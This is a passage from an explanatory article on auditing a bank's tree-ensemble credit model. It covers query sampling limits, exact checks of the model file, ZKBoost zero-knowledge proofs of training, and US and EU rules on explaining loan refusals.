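An honest owner may also have a reason to limit or alter explanations. Allana, Fletcher and colleagues note in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) that attackers can use explanations to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, or to copy the model. One defence is differential privacy, which ensures that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

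The private forests in the study choose their tests at random and use the training data only to set each leaf's majority class. With strong privacy, attackers could do no better than guess who was in the data. At that level of privacy, forests with many trees still gave explanations consistent with those from unprotected forests. A path in a private forest still describes the model correctly, but because the tests are random, an auditor who sees the test "age above 41" can't conclude that anything in the data changes at 41.

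### The right to query the model

Two queries can be enough to prove that a model breaks a rule. For example, submitting the 23-year-old's application with an income of 60,000 and again with 62,000 would show that the model breaks the income rule.

Queries that find no fault are weaker evidence. Suppose a fault affects a share p of applications, and the auditor draws n applications at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so they all miss it with probability

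(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean queries, the limit is about 0.1%. If the bank handles 100,000 applications a year, a fault of that size would affect 100 of them. Rarer faults are likely to escape altogether:

| Share of applications affected | Chance that 3,000 queries all miss the fault |
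|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many queries.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor drew the queries from. Suppose the model rejects 23-year-olds who earn between 61,900 and 62,100. If the auditor chooses ages evenly from 18 to 90 and incomes evenly up to 500,000, about one query in 180,000 will fall in that group, and 3,000 queries will have less than a 2% chance of including one. If a local employer then starts paying its trainees 62,000, the fault could affect dozens of applicants in a month. Drawing queries from last year's applications wouldn't help if hardly any of those applicants were 23 and earned that much.

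To detect the income rule, the auditor must test a 23-year-old at the right incomes. An auditor who knew the model's thresholds could test one income in each interval between them. Without the thresholds, the auditor has to guess a step size, and steps of 5,000 would miss the refusal between 60,000 and 65,000.

The auditor also has to establish that the bank's test system runs the same model as its loan office. Resubmitting 3,000 past applications and comparing the results with the original decisions would help. If they all match, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of applications where the two systems differ, but the bank could still replace the model afterward.

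### The model file

With the model file, the auditor can run an exact check instead of sampling. A split count of zero proves that the trees never use a feature directly, and a solver can search every income and age in the domain, so it can find even a very narrow faulty range. The result doesn't depend on assumptions about how applicants are distributed. If the solver finds no violation, none exists in that domain, which rules out the 0.1% that sampling leaves open.

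Besides the trees, the bank must provide the base score, the approval cut-off and any code that prepares the features, since a proof about the trees alone might not apply to the bank's decisions. To confirm that the file is the one in use, the auditor can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the hash of the file on the bank's live server.

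Even then, the file doesn't show how accurate the model will be on new applicants, or whether the payslips behind its thresholds were honest.

### The training record

The training record includes the data, where and when the bank collected them, the labels, the code and the settings. An auditor can use it to find faults that leave no recognisable trace in the trees. For instance, the auditor could find the leak in the payment reminders column by checking the dates. If the record names the brokers, the auditor could see that most of the bad broker loans came from one broker, then call the employers named on the payslips.

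An auditor could also retrain the model and compare the result with the bank's file, but an honest bank might fail this test. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary XGBoost uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between computers and compilers, so the same data and settings don't always give exactly the same trees.

The more common obstacle is that owners don't want to reveal their data or models. ZKBoost, introduced in February 2026, lets an owner prove that a model came from a particular training procedure without revealing the model or the data.

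### Proving how a model was trained

ZKBoost uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank first makes separate cryptographic commitments to the training data, the trees and the base score. A commitment hides its contents from the auditor and prevents the bank from changing them later. The bank then proves that the published training algorithm, run with published settings on the committed data, produces exactly the committed model.

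Repeating the whole training process inside a proof would be very expensive. ZKBoost instead checks the finished trees, and it can check many of them in parallel:

1. Every label is 0 or 1, and the base score is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of examples labelled 1.
2. The feature values are in the correct bins, which are the intervals that the algorithm uses as possible thresholds.
3. In every tree, each training example reaches the leaf that the bank claims.
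4. Each leaf value follows from the prediction errors of the examples in that leaf.
5. Each split has the highest gain available at its node. Where no split has a positive gain, the tree contains a dummy node, which keeps the auditor from learning the tree's shape.

The gain in the last step is

gain = ½ [ G<sub>L</sub>²/(H<sub>L</sub> + λ) + G<sub>R</sub>²/(H<sub>R</sub> + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ.

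For an example with predicted probability q and label y, the error is q − y. At a node, G is the sum of these errors and H is the sum of q(1 − q). L and R are the two sides of the split. The settings λ and γ discourage unnecessary splits.

The first example of a split has ten loans, five of them in default, each with a predicted default probability of 0.5. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the test on income has a gain of 1, and the test that splits off a single default has a gain of about 0.14. If the bank had used the second test at that node, the proof would fail.

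The proof system's numbers wrap around after a very large value, like the hours on a clock, so a dishonest bank could choose an overflow that makes the smaller gain look larger. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier systems, so their system also checks that intermediate values stay within range.

The table shows the cost of proving the training of 100 trees of depth 5, using one processor thread.

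| Training data | Features | Minutes, fast local network | Minutes, slower network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 19 | 32 | 52 GB |
| Credit card default | 23 | 22 | 38 | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 54 | 53 | 93 | 154 GB |

The time the proof takes grows in proportion to the number of trees but only slightly with the number of training examples. A bank that retrains every quarter would have time for this. But the auditor's computer has to take part throughout, and the public can't check the proof afterwards, so each new auditor would need another run.

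The bank also couldn't certify a model it had already trained with the standard software, because ZKBoost covers a modified XGBoost for yes-or-no outcomes. The modified version uses fixed-point arithmetic and replaces the logistic function with a straight line, so a score of 1 becomes a probability of 75% instead of 73%, and a score of 2 becomes 100% instead of 88%. Its accuracy was still within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's in every test.

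### Correct training and correct rules

A certificate of correct training would not rule out either of the bank's faults. The splits behind the odd refusal at 62,000 had the highest gain on the bank's data, so correct training would select them. The forged payslips wouldn't invalidate the proof either, because the commitment locks in the data without showing that they are true.

The bank could even try different selections of past loans until it got a model it liked, then commit to that selection. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining their proof with other proofs about the data, for instance that the data came from an approved source. That would narrow the bank's choices, but it would help with the payslips only if the source had checked them.

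Other zero-knowledge proofs can establish other claims. The researchers cite a 2020 system that proved the accuracy of a single tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 test cases in about 250 seconds. The same line of work includes proofs that a particular prediction came from a committed tree, which would help show that the audited model is the one in use. A 2023 system proves that training limited how much information a tree's splits gained from sensitive features.

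In principle, a bank could also prove the income rule in zero knowledge. For a model that passes the tree-by-tree monotonicity check, the proof would only have to compare leaf values within each tree. ZKBoost doesn't include such a proof.

### Duties to explain and duties to verify

The bank's duty to explain its decisions is much better established in law than a duty to verify that the model behaves as it should.

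In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to specific reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't just report that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must disclose the real reasons even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, but they needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

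The bank could therefore tell the 23-year-old that the reason was "income". That would be accurate, but the applicant would assume that 62,000 was too low, although the model would have approved them at 60,000. The bank could just as accurately give "application channel" as the reason for refusing an honest broker's client.

Lenders can select the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. This is simple for a scorecard that gives each factor its own points, and interventional SHAP values with all applicants as the background would give the same result. A tree ensemble with interactions doesn't give each factor its own points, so the reasons can depend on the attribution method.

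They can also change when the bank retrains its model, as Caraker and colleagues point out. Each refusal notice could still be accurate, because it only has to describe the model that made the decision.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew its two circulars on giving reasons for refusals based on complex algorithms and AI, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation itself still applies. A 2026 rule then gave lenders less reason to look for proxies such as postcode. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, it removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy's unequal effects without intending to discriminate. The summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and lists no change to refusal notices.

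The nearest US counterpart to a duty to verify is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking regulators and aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers model validation and monitoring but isn't binding. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards". The same overhaul rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

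Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

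Article 13 doesn't apply to these systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is mostly postponed until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

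Apart from its outright bans, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. For a bank that retrains its model every quarter, whether the Act applies could depend on whether new thresholds count as a significant design change.

The postponed sections also contain duties closer to verification. Providers will have to test high-risk systems and make them appropriately accurate, but they won't have to prove that a model obeys a rule on every input. An outside body won't normally check a credit model before its release. Under the European Union's amended rules, independent assessment bodies currently handle only the biometric systems in Annex III. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation kept under the Act, but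 documentation alone wouldn't let them run a solver on the trees.
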